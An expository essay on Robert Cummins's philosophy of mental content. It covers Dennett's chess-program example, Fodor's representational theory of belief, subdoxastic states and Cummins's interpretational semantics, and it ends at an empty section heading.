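# Robert Cummins on how beliefs get their content, and on content carried by structure alone

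## Background: content, data structures and a chess program

In the philosophy of mind, the content of a mental state is what that state is about. When John believes that Paris is north of London, the content of his belief is that Paris is north of London. Philosophers have long asked how a physical thing, such as a brain or a computer, can have states with content. The usual answer is that it contains representations, which are inner symbols, images or other items that stand for things outside it. Robert Cummins, a philosopher of mind and cognitive science at the University of California, Davis, argued that this answer is incomplete because a system's structure can also carry content that none of its representations has. The relevant texts are his paper *Inexplicit Information* (1986) and two books, *Meaning and Mental Representation* (1989) and *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*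 (1996).

The 1986 paper starts from a remark about a chess program. In 1977 the philosopher Daniel Dennett reviewed *The Language of Thought*, a book in which Jerry Fodor argued that thinking takes place in an inner code of sentence-like symbols. Dennett recalled that the designer of a chess-playing program had criticized a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The criticism was useful because anyone playing against the program could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. By Dennett's account, the program contained many levels of explicit representation, but nothing at any level meant roughly "I should get my queen out early". In what he called an innocent sense, the habit was an emergent property of the program's computations. The passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* gives in full,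 became a widely cited objection to Fodor, though Cummins used it for a different purpose.

### What the running system builds

Before interpreting Dennett's remark, Cummins corrected its reference to representations in the program. A program is a set of instructions, and a machine that executes them may build representations that appear nowhere in the text, so reading the instructions settles rather little. Suppose the machine, which Cummins named CHESS, has an instruction to construct the goal of deploying the currently highest-rated piece whenever circumstance C obtains. The instruction does not mention the queen. But if the way CHESS usually opens brings about C early in the game, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, CHESS will regularly construct the goal DEPLOY THE QUEEN at that stage. So the place to look for representations is the system at run time, while the machine is executing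 the program.

Programmers easily produce unintended effects of this sort, and Cummins thought it quite likely that the real program was an example. If so, he found the case boring, because the goal would be explicitly present after all, and an engineer who inspected the machine's memory at the right moment in the opening would find it. To preserve the puzzle, he stipulated that CHESS never constructs or uses a representation with the content DEPLOY THE QUEEN, and he took this to be what Dennett had intended.

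The designer's criticism may have meant only that CHESS plays as it would if its program gave it the explicit goal of bringing the queen out early. People who work with chess programs routinely talk this way to predict moves. In notes on Dennett under the initials JMC (1981), the computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that someone told that a program valued rooks no more highly than knights could use this to predict its behaviour. Such talk works equally well whatever is going on inside the machine, so two programs that always made the same moves would get the same description, even if they were built very differently.

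Cummins preferred a more demanding interpretation, on which the information that the queen should come out early really is in CHESS, in some sense that helps to explain how it plays, although CHESS does not explicitly represent it. The criticism is then a claim about how the program works, and it could be true of one program and false of another that makes exactly the same moves. Dennett's wording partly supports each interpretation. He praised the description as useful and predictive, which suits the as-if interpretation, but he also traced the habit to the program's computational processes, which suits the explanatory one. Cummins suspected that Dennett did not distinguish the two, because he was an instrumentalist about goals (someone who thinks that having a goal is just behaving in ways that talk of the goal usefully predicts). Cummins thought that Dennett should distinguish them, and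 complained that his general theory encourages people to attribute beliefs and goals to a system without asking how these relate to what the system explicitly represents, or what gives them their content.

In 1986 Cummins wrote of "inexplicit information", though he had qualms about the word "information". The philosopher Fred Dretske had used it in such a way that a system can have the information that the queen is in danger only if the queen is in danger. Cummins saw merit in this usage but could not adopt it, because he needed to allow for false information. The chess case shows why, since in 1996 he gave "one should develop the queen early" as a plain example of a falsehood. His 1989 book avoids the difficulty by using "inexplicit content" instead.

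### Contents, states and data structures

In 1989 Cummins declined to define "content" in advance and used it as a generic term for whatever underlies such properties as being true or being about something. He used "intentional state" to mean an ordinary propositional attitude, such as a belief or a desire, that someone takes towards a content. A player who believes that her queen is safe and a player who only wants her queen to be safe are in different intentional states with the same content. A representation is a state or object inside a system that itself has content. This definition does not require the system to believe or want anything.

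A data structure is an organised item of data that a program builds, stores and operates on while it runs. In his 1996 book Cummins describes a chess machine that keeps track of the board in a matrix, POS(row, col), with one entry for each of the 64 squares. At a certain point in an endgame the entries are

POS(1,7) = k, POS(2,6) = B, POS(3,5) = KN, POS(3,7) = K,

and every other entry is 0. The matrix is a data structure. It is also a representation, because it stands for a position in which a king, a bishop and a knight face a lone king. Philosophers say that a representation is tokened when an actual instance of it is present in the system. An instruction to update the current position whenever the opponent has moved is in the program from the start, but it specifies no particular arrangement of pieces. Only when the machine executes it, with the opponent's king on a certain square, does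 the machine token a representation of that arrangement.

The same matrix roughly illustrates the computational theory of cognition, which Cummins took as the setting for his 1989 book. According to this theory, cognition is the rule-governed manipulation of symbolic data structures. Cummins drew on the philosopher John Haugeland, who had called such systems automatic interpreted formal systems. They are formal because their operations depend only on the shapes and arrangement of the symbols, interpreted because the symbols stand for something, and automatic because they carry out the operations without help. A chess machine can move a K from one cell of its matrix to a neighbouring cell by rules that refer only to letters and cell numbers, and the result will still represent the position after a king move. Haugeland's summary, as reported in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The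 Computational Theory of Mind*, was that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. The theory was orthodox for many years. Cummins eventually gave it up, as he notes in his publication list on PhilPeople's *Robert Cummins* page, so the 1989 book is best read as an inquiry into what the theory requires.

Its main rival at the time was connectionism, which explains cognition by means of neural networks. A network consists of many simple processors, or units, with connections between them. Each unit has an activation, a number that is its output at a given moment. Each connection has a weight, a lasting number that fixes how strongly the activation of one unit raises or lowers that of the next. In the usual arrangement, a unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight of the connection it arrives on, adds up the products together with a constant, the bias,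 and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

a_j = f(Σ_i w_ij a_i + b_j),

where a_j is the activation of unit j, w_ij is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j, and b_j is the bias. If f leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into 0, and the bias is 0, then a unit that receives activations of 1 and 0.5 over weights of 0.8 and −0.4 has an activation of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In a network that plays chess, the activations of the input units might encode which piece stands on which square, so that activations throughout the network change with every new position. The weights stay the same from one move to the next. Training sets them, by a long series of small adjustments that bring the network's outputs closer to the desired ones.

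Connectionists, as Cummins described them in 1989, locate a network's representations in the activation levels of whole groups of units, in the strengths of the connections, or in both. In the chess machine with its matrix, the symbols that the machine manipulates are themselves what has content. In a network with fully distributed representation, by contrast, each step of the computation works on single activations and weights, while content attaches to a pattern across many units.

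### Two problems about representation, and three kinds of content

Connectionists and defenders of symbols disagree about which things in a system do the representing. Cummins called this the Problem of Representations, in the plural, and left it to empirical science. He knew of only four proposals: mind-stuff that takes on the forms of the things perceived, as scholastic philosophers held; images, which Berkeley and Hume favoured; symbols; and states of the nervous system that can be identified only at the level of neurophysiology. The problem is fairly easy for a chess machine, because an engineer who established that the move-finding routines consult the matrix POS, and not a stored picture of the board, would have found a representation.

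The engineer would still not have explained what makes the matrix stand for a chess position, since the same letters and zeros might have stood for a seating plan or for nothing at all. Cummins called this the Problem of Representation, in the singular, and regarded it as a typical problem in the philosophy of science. He again found four answers in the literature. One is similarity, as when a picture resembles its subject. Another is covariance, according to which a structure in a frog's visual cortex is a motion detector just because it fires when something moves in the frog's field of vision. A third is adaptational role. On this view, the orientation of a bee's dance represents the location of flowers, even if the flowers are often not there, because the dance continues to be replicated as a result of the occasions when other bees did find flowers there. The fourth is functional role,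 the part that a state plays in the workings of the whole system.

The problems are distinct, but a solution to one can rule out solutions to the other. For instance, if mental representations are symbols, they cannot get their content from similarity. The letter K does not look like a king, and it is hard to say what would resemble a number.

Cummins used a comparison from Dennett to explain why scientists should care about the philosophical problem of content. Psychologists explain what people do by appeal to the content of inner states, but they take the notion of content for granted, which is like taking out a loan. If nobody can give an account of representation that is consistent with the theories that assume it, those theories are to that extent ill founded. Cummins also insisted on asking what representation is for one theory at a time. He considered the question hopelessly unconstrained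 with no theory in view, since connectionists, neuroscientists and ordinary people who talk of beliefs may well be using different notions. He asked instead what representation must be if the computational theory of cognition is to be true and explanatory, just as a philosopher of physics asks what space must be if general relativity is to be true and explanatory.

Cummins thought that even complete solutions to both problems would leave some content unexplained, because representations are not the only things that have content. Represented content is the content of a representation in the system, such as the arrangement of pieces that POS stands for. Intentional content is the content of a belief, a desire or another propositional attitude, such as a human player's belief that the queen should come out early. It is disputed whether intentional content is a separate kind. Fodor held that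 a belief gets its content from a representation inside the believer, which would make intentional content derivative of represented content. Cummins called that a controversial empirical theory and wanted to leave open the possibility that someone really has a belief even though no representation in that person has the same content.

Inexplicit content is content that a system has even though nothing tokened in it has that content. If the explanatory interpretation of the designer's criticism is correct, the information about the queen is inexplicit, whether it comes from the order in which CHESS considers its pieces, the way good opponents respond to it, or some other feature of the set-up. Cummins held in 1986 that attributing such content to a system is legitimate and can be essential to explaining what the system does. But he thought such an attribution does not describe what the system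 knows or believes, so the designer was wrong to say "it thinks."

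## The theory that beliefs inherit their content from representations

One influential theory of belief, in its simplest form, implies that CHESS could not believe that its queen should come out early without tokening a representation with that content. In 1989 Cummins named this theory the representational theory of intentionality and defined it as the view that intentional states inherit their contents from representations that are their constituents. He attributed the theory itself mainly to Fodor. When he restated it in *Truth and Meaning* (2002), he also credited the philosopher Stephen Schiffer and others, and described an attitude as a mental representation in a cognitive role.

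Fodor gave his own formulation in the first chapter of *Psychosemantics* (1987), which José Luis Bermúdez reprinted in *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006). For any organism O and any attitude A towards a proposition P, there is a functional relation R and a mental representation M such that

M means that P, and O has A if and only if O bears R to M.

If A is the belief that it is raining, M is an inner symbol that means that it is raining, and R is whatever relation to a symbol amounts to believing. Fodor's Representational Theory of Mind adds that mental processes are causal sequences of tokenings of such symbols. Fodor also took the symbols to form a language. The theory Cummins named does not require this, because a representation can have a whole proposition as its content without having a grammar. Cummins's example was Paul Revere's lanterns, which signalled the route of the British troops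 in 1775.

### One content in two boxes

Both philosophers explained the relation R in terms of boxes, a shorthand that Fodor credited to Schiffer. To have a belief is to have a representation in one's "belief box", and to have a desire is to have a representation in one's "desire box". The boxes are functional roles and need not be places in the brain. Cummins distinguished them by which processes can put things in and take things out. Inference can use whatever is in the belief box as a premise, while whatever is in the desire box is available as a goal, a condition whose satisfaction ends a cycle of processing.

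Morgan and Piccinini (2017), in *Towards a Cognitive Neuroscience of Intentionality*, illustrate the theory with the content that the light is on, which can be believed or desired. Suppose that Ann enters a dark study, wanting to read, and let L be her mental representation that the light is on. From her desire to read and her belief that she cannot read unless the light is on, her planning processes derive the goal of having the light on, and they put a token of L in her desire box. They then search her belief box for a way to achieve this goal, find a representation that pressing the switch turns on the light, and cause her to press the switch. The light comes on, and her visual system puts a second token of L in her belief box. The goal is now satisfied, so the search ends and the first token leaves the desire box.

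With the second token of L in her belief box, Ann can draw inferences that she couldn't draw from the first. If she also believes that the neighbours can see in when the light is on, she can infer that they can see in now. While L was only in her desire box, it gave her no reason to think so, since wanting the light on is no evidence that it is on. Both tokens mean that the light is on, because their content comes from the representation, and the box each is in makes it a desire or a belief.

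### What the theory explains

As the example illustrates, the theory explains why attitudes have propositional contents and how someone can take different attitudes towards the same proposition. Cummins acknowledged both merits. Philosophers often say that belief and desire differ in direction of fit, since a belief is satisfied when it fits the world and a desire when the world comes to fit it. The boxes suggest a mechanism for this difference. If the bulb fails, perception should remove L from Ann's belief box, whereas a token of L in her desire box should stay and lead her to look for a new bulb.

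The theory also offers an explanation of how a content can help cause action, which is what Fodor most valued in it. He pointed out that common sense relies on generalizations roughly like this one: if someone wants P, believes that P will not happen unless Q does, and believes that she can bring about Q, then, other things being equal, she will try to bring about Q. This holds whatever P and Q are, but only if the same P and Q recur in the right places. If Ann wanted to read but thought that painting, not reading, required light, she would lose her reason for pressing the switch. A psychology that identified her states without mentioning their contents would leave out this pattern.

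Fodor used syntax to explain how a physical system could conform to such patterns. He described syntax, to a first approximation, as an abstract feature of a symbol's shape. A symbol's shape can determine its causes and effects, much as a key's shape determines which locks it will open. Modern logicians had shown that, within limits, rules about shape can mirror relations of meaning. For example, a machine can follow the rule that whenever it contains the strings "P" and "P → Q", it writes down "Q". Although the machine responds only to shapes, it will draw only true conclusions from true premises if the arrow means "if ... then".

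Fodor thought this explained why a train of thought so often resembles an argument. When Sherlock Holmes tells Watson how he solved the case of the speckled band, he mentions a ventilator, a dummy bell-rope and a bed clamped to the floor. These led him to suspect a snake, and they are also good grounds for the suspicion, so Holmes expects them to convince Watson.

However, content plays only an indirect part in the causation. A machine that responds to the shapes of its symbols would do exactly the same things if those symbols meant something else. Fodor accepted this, and held that the laws of psychology typically concern contents, while the mechanisms that sustain those laws are computational. The theory explains how states with the right meanings can reliably cause one another, provided that something else gives the symbols their meanings.

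In 2002 Cummins questioned how much a symbol in Fodor's language of thought could explain even on these terms. Suppose someone asks you to milk the cow, and you go to the barn to find it. To recognize the cow, you must know what cows look like. A mental word for cows is as arbitrary as the English word and contains no such information, so its occurrence signals only that you have recognized the cow. You then have to find the udder, and the mental word helps only if it leads you to stored knowledge about cows. Cummins allowed that a defender of the language of thought could say that this knowledge consists of mental sentences, for instance that cows have udders between their back legs. The example therefore doesn't refute the theory of belief, but it implies that most of the explanation lies in a large body of stored knowledge rather than in single symbols, and it leaves open whether that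 knowledge consists of sentences.

### Representations that nobody believes

Morgan and Piccinini call the representational theory the mainstream view of recent decades. Cummins said in 1989 that it was "no truism", and he thought that philosophers who took it for granted had misunderstood what scientists use representations to explain. His example was a parser, a system that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. Given "The dog that chased the cat slept", a parser might build a data structure that groups the first six words as a noun phrase and marks them as the subject of "slept". Psycholinguists suppose that something similar happens in people who understand the sentence, including people who have never heard of noun phrases. Cummins said that a parser's data structures are not even initially plausible as the contents of beliefs, yet psycholinguistics had started all the talk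 of representation.

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, had already given a detailed account of the difference. He used "subdoxastic" for psychological states that help to cause beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. One of his examples comes from Bela Julesz's experiments on depth perception. Julesz showed each eye a random pattern of black and white dots. When the two patterns were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted a section of one pattern sideways, that section appeared in front of or behind the rest, depending on the direction of the shift. The viewers presumably believed that some dots looked nearer than others, but they could not say why. Their visual systems must have registered the mismatch between the two images, and Stich thought it intuitively clear that the states that registered it were not beliefs.

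Stich found two differences between subdoxastic states and beliefs. First, normal adults can become conscious of their beliefs and can usually report them when asked, but an ordinary viewer cannot report a mismatch between her retinal images. Second, almost any belief can help to produce almost any other, given suitable further beliefs, whereas a subdoxastic state contributes only to a narrow range of conclusions. Suppose that your language system stores a certain grammatical rule, and you believe that if this rule is correct, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. You will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule is not available to combine with your belief. A linguist who consciously believed the rule probably would. Stich doubted that speakers store their grammar rule by rule, but the contrast does not depend on that.

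One of Stich's cases is less clear. Eckhard Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly said she looked more attractive in the retouched one, but most could not identify any difference. Some might have noticed the pupils if someone had asked, which makes the state that registered pupil size look more like an ordinary belief that has not yet come to mind. Stich preferred to say that the question would lead them to form a new belief. He argued that until then the information could not combine freely with their other beliefs. For example, a man who already thought the girl's earlobes had been enlarged would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features had been.

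The philosopher Gilbert Harman counted many more states as beliefs. He argued that perceiving involves inference at every stage, starting from the stimulation of the retina, and that whatever serves as data for inference is in some sense believed. Stich agreed that perception may well involve inference at every stage, but he rejected the principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. Stich's view seems better, because Harman could not specify what a perceiver believes when light stimulates her retina, and because psychologists would still need a word for the states that people can report and reason from freely, even if everyone adopted Harman's usage.

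The parser does not by itself count against the representational theory. The theory implies that believing requires a representation in the belief box, but not that every representation is in that box, so a defender can say that the parser's data structures are elsewhere. Stich's account even helps with this, because it describes a belief box fairly well. He pictured beliefs as a single system, open to consciousness and connected throughout by inference, with subdoxastic states in separate systems for special purposes. His account of representation is less helpful to the theory. He suggested that to say a state represents that p is to say that it resembles the belief that p in some interesting respect, such as its causes or its part in inference. If so, the notion of representation depends on that of belief, and explaining the content of beliefs by appeal to representations would be circular.

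The parser does undermine the assumption that a theory of mental representation must also be a theory of what people believe. Cummins thought this assumption had distorted the whole subject. It makes the problem so hard that philosophers who accept it never look for further constraints, and so never ask what representations do in an actual psychological theory, such as John Anderson's ACT* of 1983. The computational theory of cognition uses a notion of representation that applies to computational systems in general, whether or not they have beliefs. Morgan and Piccinini reached a similar conclusion from neuroscience. They defended the representational theory, but argued that representations in the neuroscientific sense also occur in mindless systems such as plants, so the theory's supporters still have to identify a distinctively mental kind.

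Dennett (1988) raised a related difficulty in his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*. Fodor had argued that common-sense psychology would be vindicated if a good theory of the mind were committed to entities that, like the attitudes, have contents and act as causes. Dennett asked what Fodor would say about someone who accepted such entities but found them too unlike beliefs and desires to vindicate anything. Subdoxastic states show that this is a real possibility, since they have contents and help to cause behaviour. Fodor had acknowledged in his book that many symbol-processing operations correspond to nothing that a person, as opposed to her nervous system, ever does. He did not think this mattered, because molecular physics vindicates the ordinary distinction between solids and liquids even though it classes glass as a liquid. That answer is reasonable as long as some of the representations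 psychologists discover behave like beliefs, but it gives no assurance that any will.

### Beliefs with no matching representation

The theory would face a more direct threat if someone could truly be said to believe something without having a matching representation. Cummins wanted to leave this possibility open, and in 1989 he cited Dennett and Robert Stalnaker among those who had explored it. His own account of representation gave him another reason to separate belief from representation, and in 1996 he proposed a different account of attitudes.

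Morgan and Piccinini use the name interpretivism for a view of belief they associate with Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, an attribution of belief is true if it belongs to the most charitable and predictive interpretation of the system's behaviour as a whole. The attribution need not refer to any particular item inside the system, so there can be beliefs without matching representations. But if attributing a belief only summarizes what someone tends to do, it is hard to see how the belief could explain why she does it. Morgan and Piccinini complain that interpretivists have not adequately explained how the brain's computational processes are related to the contentful states that psychologists set out to explain.

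The designer's remark about the rival chess program is the best-known case of this kind. Dennett applied the point to human belief as well, because he saw no reason to think that the relation between talk of beliefs and talk of psychological processes would be "any more direct" in people.

Fodor quoted the whole passage in *Psychosemantics* and took it seriously. He distinguished the problem it raises from the easier problem of beliefs that someone has never thought about, such as an obscure consequence of number theory that she would accept if she saw the proof. For those beliefs, he could say that a merely dispositional belief corresponds to a disposition to token a representation, while a belief that occurs to someone requires an actual token. The chess program is different because, as Fodor conceded, it does operate on the principle of getting the queen out early, without tokening any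 symbol that expresses that principle.

He also could not save his theory by supposing that the program at least represents the more detailed rules that produce the habit. Citing earlier work by Cummins, he noted that for any machine that computes a function by executing an explicit algorithm, there is a hard-wired machine that computes the same function without one. Some rules must in any case be built into the hardware, because a computer that contained only representations of its rules would do nothing when switched on, like a blackboard with the rules written on it.

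To solve this, Fodor restricted the theory to what he called core cases. Chemists who identify water with H2O do not expect the water in the Charles River to be pure, so its impurities do not refute them. In the same way, he argued, an attitude requires a matching representation only when it is an episode in a mental process, that is, one of the steps by which the system gets from one state to another. His motto was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The rules that govern the steps may go unrepresented, but the contents of the thoughts that make up the steps must be represented.

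If the chess machine never consults a rule about the queen in choosing its moves, the thought that the queen should come out early is never an episode in its mental life, and Fodor's theory does not require a token of it. But the machine does compute over actual and possible positions, so it must represent these explicitly. In the machine with the matrix POS, the entries for the pieces are the representations the theory requires. Fodor said that if a machine chose its moves without tokening any positions, the representational theory of chess playing would be false of it.

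Fodor's reply is good, but it concedes a lot. His original formula linked every attitude to a representation, and he now admitted that either can occur without the other. He also allowed that a system can operate on a principle with a definite content that nothing in the system expresses, which is very close to what Cummins meant by inexplicit content. Fodor set such cases aside as derivative because he was defending a theory of thoughts. Cummins also denied that CHESS believes anything about early queen moves, but he thought such cases mattered in their own right to explaining what a system does.

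The restriction also needs an independent test of what counts as an episode in a mental process. Fodor defined mental processes as sequences of tokened representations, so it would be empty to add that every episode in one involves a representation. He recognized that chemists may disregard the Charles River only because they have separate grounds for saying that it is impure. An engineer can apply a comparable test to a chess program by finding out whether consulting a rule is one of the steps in its operation. The test is much harder to apply to people. Suppose a player regularly brings her queen out early but sincerely denies that she thinks she should. Her friends may say that she believes in early queen moves, and may predict her play very well on that basis. Fodor could treat their remark as he treated the designer's, provided that no such thought is a step in her choice of moves.

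Dennett suggested that a great many ordinary attributions of belief are like this one. Fodor's reply shows that his theory can accommodate the chess program, but it doesn't show that most human beliefs are like the program's representations of the board rather than its tendency to bring its queen out early. Psychologists would have to find that out by studying how people think, which is why Cummins insisted that the theory was empirical.

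## What makes a data structure represent, and what a belief adds

A belief can inherit its content from a representation only if the representation has content. Cummins explained how representations in computational systems get their content in *Interpretational Semantics*, the eighth chapter of his 1989 book. He had already rejected similarity, covariance and adaptational role, which left functional role as the only candidate. He started with an adding machine rather than the mind, and asked what representation contributes to the usual explanation of how the machine adds, because the computational theory of cognition is meant to explain thinking in the same way, with the same notion of representation.

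### How an adding machine represents numbers

Addition takes a pair of numbers to their sum. Numbers are not states of any physical object, and a machine can only go from one physical state to another, so no machine can literally take in 2 and 3 and put out 5. Suppose someone presses the buttons clear, 2, plus, 3 and equals, and the machine displays "5". Cummins called the function from sequences of button presses to displays g, and said that the machine satisfies g, since the inputs and outputs of g are states of the machine itself.

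An interpretation, I, assigns numbers to these states. In Cummins's terms, the machine instantiates addition if there is an interpretation such that, for any sequence of presses x and any display y,

g(x) = y if and only if +(I(x)) = I(y).

In the example, I takes the button presses to the pair (2, 3) and the display to the number 5, which is the sum of that pair. Cummins drew the arrangement as a picture that reminded him of Tower Bridge in London:

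```
addition:        (2, 3)      ------------>      5
                   |                            |
                   I                            I
                   |                            |
g:        clear, 2, +, 3, =  ------------>  display "5"
```

The lower span is the physical process, the upper span is addition, and the two towers are the interpretation. The interpretation has to connect the two spans for all the sums in the machine's range, because even a broken machine that always displayed "5" would get 2 + 3 right.

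The adding machine does more than satisfy g. A mousetrap satisfies a function from being tripped to snapping shut, but it doesn't compute anything. The adding machine gets from button presses to the display by executing a program, much as a cook gets from eggs to hollandaise sauce by following a recipe. Each step of the program is a simple function that the machine just satisfies, and the output of one step causes the next.

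According to Cummins, the display represents 5 because the machine instantiates addition under this interpretation, and no further fact is required. This is easy to overlook because the shape "5" already means five to us. Suppose the manufacturer crossed the wires, so that a "7" lights up wherever a "5" should and vice versa. After someone enters 2 + 3, the display reads "7", but in the machine that shape represents 5, since the formula holds only if I takes it to 5. We would call this display scrambled, and Cummins pointed out that this makes sense only if displays have a meaning in the machine that is independent of their conventional one. An archaeologist who dug up an adding machine with unfamiliar markings could turn the handle and watch the display change, but she would not know what the markings represented until she found an interpretation that made the changes come out as sums.

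Cummins thought that the machine represents numbers because it adds, and that this is more important than the natural explanation that it adds because it represents numbers. Likewise, the chess machine's matrix POS stands for a chess position if the routines that operate on it change it in step with the moves of a chess game.

### Representation as a by-product of simulation

Cummins called this s-representation, where the "s" is for simulation. He thought that mathematical science had relied on it since Galileo, who used geometry to prove a result about motion. Suppose one body accelerates uniformly from rest to 10 metres per second in 4 seconds, and another moves at a steady 5 metres per second for the same time. Galileo represented the first by a triangle whose height stands for the time and whose base stands for the final speed, and the second by a rectangle with the same height and half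 the base. The areas stand for the distances travelled. The area of the triangle is ½ × 10 × 4 = 20, and that of the rectangle is 5 × 4 = 20, so both bodies travel 20 metres.

As Cummins noted in an earlier chapter of the book, the diagram's lines stand for times and speeds, its areas stand for distances, and no part of it shows the path that either body takes. The diagram therefore does not resemble the motion. Galileo stipulated what the lines and areas were to represent, but his stipulation alone would not have been enough. The areas represent distances because the laws of geometry relate the areas to one another just as the laws of mechanics relate the distances.

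Since s-representation depends on simulation, it comes in degrees. A programmer working on a bridge-playing program might say that a certain data structure represents the opponent's hand. If the program plays hopelessly, Cummins held, she should say only that she meant it to represent the hand. A symbol such as "K-clubs" means the king of clubs to her, but it doesn't represent that card in the system unless the system's processes treat it appropriately. She may be able to fix this by correcting a bug in those processes, without changing the data structure. If the program plays fairly well, with occasional lapses, it is more natural to say that the structure sometimes misrepresents the hand. Cummins saw no sharp line between misrepresenting something and failing to represent it.

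S-representation is also relative to what is simulated. A set of linear equations may model one economy well and another poorly, and Cummins thought it a misunderstanding to ask which economy the equations really represent. Galileo's figures represent plane figures perfectly but motion imperfectly.

This relativity helped Cummins with what Fodor called the disjunction problem, which had troubled covariance theories. If a symbol represents whatever regularly causes it, and horses on dark nights regularly cause the symbol COW, then COW seems to mean "cow or horse on a dark night", and applying it to a horse on a dark night is no longer a mistake. Cummins conceded that when a system simulates something imperfectly, it probably simulates something else better. But a poor model of the weather is still a poor model of the weather, even if it is also a perfect model of something of no interest to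 us.

### The problem of direct interpretation

So far, an interpretation has been any assignment of numbers to states that makes the formula come out true. Cummins admitted that this is much too liberal. If I may be any assignment whatever, someone could interpret an adding machine as a multiplying machine by working out each product herself and declaring that the display represents it. Two sums are enough to show what goes wrong:

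| Buttons pressed | Display | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | "4" | 4 | 4 |
| 1 + 3 | "4" | 4 | 3 |

For the machine to count as a multiplier, the same "4" must represent 4 after the first sequence and 3 after the second. The interpreter cannot tell from the display alone which number to choose. She has to look at the buttons, multiply the numbers and disregard the display, so she is doing the multiplication and the machine contributes nothing. Cummins called this cheating. On the liberal notion of interpretation, the hard work engineers did to build calculators that multiply as well as add was unnecessary.

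One remedy is to require that an interpretation preserve structure. This means that g and the function it instantiates must be isomorphic, so that their elements correspond one to one and corresponding elements are related in corresponding ways. Cummins observed that addition and multiplication are not isomorphic, because multiplying any number by 0 gives 0, and no number behaves like that in addition. The requirement is still too weak, because an interpreter who multiplies whatever the display represents by 2π can treat the machine as computing 2π(x + y), although it only ever computes x + y.

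An adder can still be interpreted as multiplying if no numeral represents 0. Let each numeral n represent 2 to the power n. The buttons "2" and "3" then represent 4 and 8, the display "5" represents 32, and 4 × 8 = 32. This works for every sum, and the interpreter has to consult the display each time. Slide rules also multiply numbers by adding lengths, and people accept that they really multiply. So a structure-preserving interpretation that makes an adder multiply may be legitimate, but it is hard to say how much an interpretation may contribute to the result.

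Cummins answered that an interpretation must be direct, meaning that the system, not the interpretation, has to compute the function. He admitted that he did not know how to define directness. He considered requiring that the interpreter not build the function into the interpretation and not ignore the machine's inputs and outputs, but he found ways round both conditions. She could satisfy the first by looking up products in a huge table instead of calculating them, although somebody would have had to calculate them to make the table. She could satisfy the second trivially, by adopting a rule that a display of "5" means "no answer" and otherwise ignoring the display. He also could not simply ban interpretations that require effort, because a machine that adds in base 3 really does add, even though most people would find translating its displays as hard as adding.

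He also described a case in which the interpretation is simple but the function is peculiar. The function is exactly like addition, except that Richard Nixon replaces the number 5. An adding machine instantiates this function if "5" represents Nixon. Cummins replied that nothing in the machine keeps track of Nixon, who is involved only because someone made up a function that includes him. That seems right, but Cummins acknowledged that he had no general account of which functions are fit to be simulated.

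Cummins eventually argued that the problem must have a solution, because the standard explanation of adding machines is correct and presupposes a nontrivial notion of interpretation. The explanation's success is a good reason to think that some restriction on interpretation is right. But it provides little guidance in harder cases, because with an adding machine everyone already knows that the upper span of the bridge should be addition. Researchers who try to read content out of neural networks face the same problem without knowing the upper span in advance.

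Cummins recognized that the upper span may also be missing in much of human thought. The theory requires a specification of what a thinker does that is independent of how she does it, as arithmetic specifies what a calculator does. He doubted that such specifications exist for recognizing faces or choosing clothes. There are rules about what to wear and what needs ironing, but no laws of clothing for a mind to simulate in the way that Galileo's geometry simulates the laws of motion. If people can still think intelligently about clothes, the Tower Bridge picture of cognition is incomplete.

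### Why beliefs do not fit

Even if someone defined directness, a representation would have more than one content. Logicians can assign a code number to every expression of a language, a technique that goes back to Kurt Gödel. Any system that simulates some process therefore also simulates a function from the code numbers of descriptions of its inputs to those of descriptions of its outputs. Cummins accepted that this makes representational content easy to come by, but denied that it undermines explanations like the one of the adding machine. Those explanations rely on the machine simulating addition, and they still hold if it simulates other things too.

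When John believes that Paris is north of London, we take him to have a belief about two cities, not about their code numbers. Suppose his belief inherits its content from a data structure that s-represents the positions of the cities. The same structure also s-represents a relation between numbers. If the belief inherits everything the structure represents, John also has a belief about numbers that he would never recognize as his. If it inherits only the content about the cities, something other than the structure must have selected that content. In 1989 Cummins called the representational theory of intentionality "extremely problematic" for anyone who accepts the computational theory of cognition and his account of representation, and one clear reason is that the same structure represents so many things.

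Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, explains why the mismatch matters to many philosophers. On the received view of mental representation, as she describes it, a representational state has its content essentially, so a state with different content would be a different type of state. An adding machine's display does not meet this standard, because the same physical state has different contents under different interpretations.

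A defender might select the right content by asking how the system uses the representation. John uses his to plan trips to France, so it would be about cities. Cummins rejected this suggestion. If using a representation means feeding it into further computations, those computations have alternative interpretations too. The system's interactions with the world do not settle the content either, in his view, because they depend only on the physical structure of its states, which is the same under every interpretation. He imagined a robot that collects rubbish, which would collect just as much whether its states represented its surroundings or a numerical function with the same structure.

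That reply is too quick. Cummins shows that the alternative interpretations make no difference to the robot's success, but a defender can agree and still prefer the interpretation that mentions rubbish, because rubbish is what ends up in the bin. A numerical interpretation would need a translation from numbers to rubbish before it could explain why the bin is full. In the next chapter Cummins gives a stronger argument, that bringing in the environment does not make an interpretation unique because there is no single best way to describe the environment. This suggests that the choice of interpretation depends partly on what we want to explain, which is acceptable for a model of an economy but harder to accept for what John believes.

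Beliefs also differ from data structures in how their contents depend on the world outside the believer. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that its rivers and taps contain XYZ, a substance that looks and tastes like H2O but isn't. Many philosophers conclude that an Earthling who thinks that water is wet has a belief about H2O, while her exact double on Twin Earth has a belief about XYZ. Philosophers call such content wide. The doubles carry out the same computations, and the computational theory aims to explain the capacities they share, which a system could have in very different surroundings. In *Mental Representation and Meaning*, the second chapter of the 1989 book, Cummins said that data structures probably cannot be made to carry wide content. But he mentioned a modified inheritance theory, in which a belief gets a narrower content from its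 representation and some further condition outside psychology turns that into the wide content. The 1989 arguments therefore leave open that representations supply part of a belief's content, though they make it hard to see how representations could supply all of it.

### Targets

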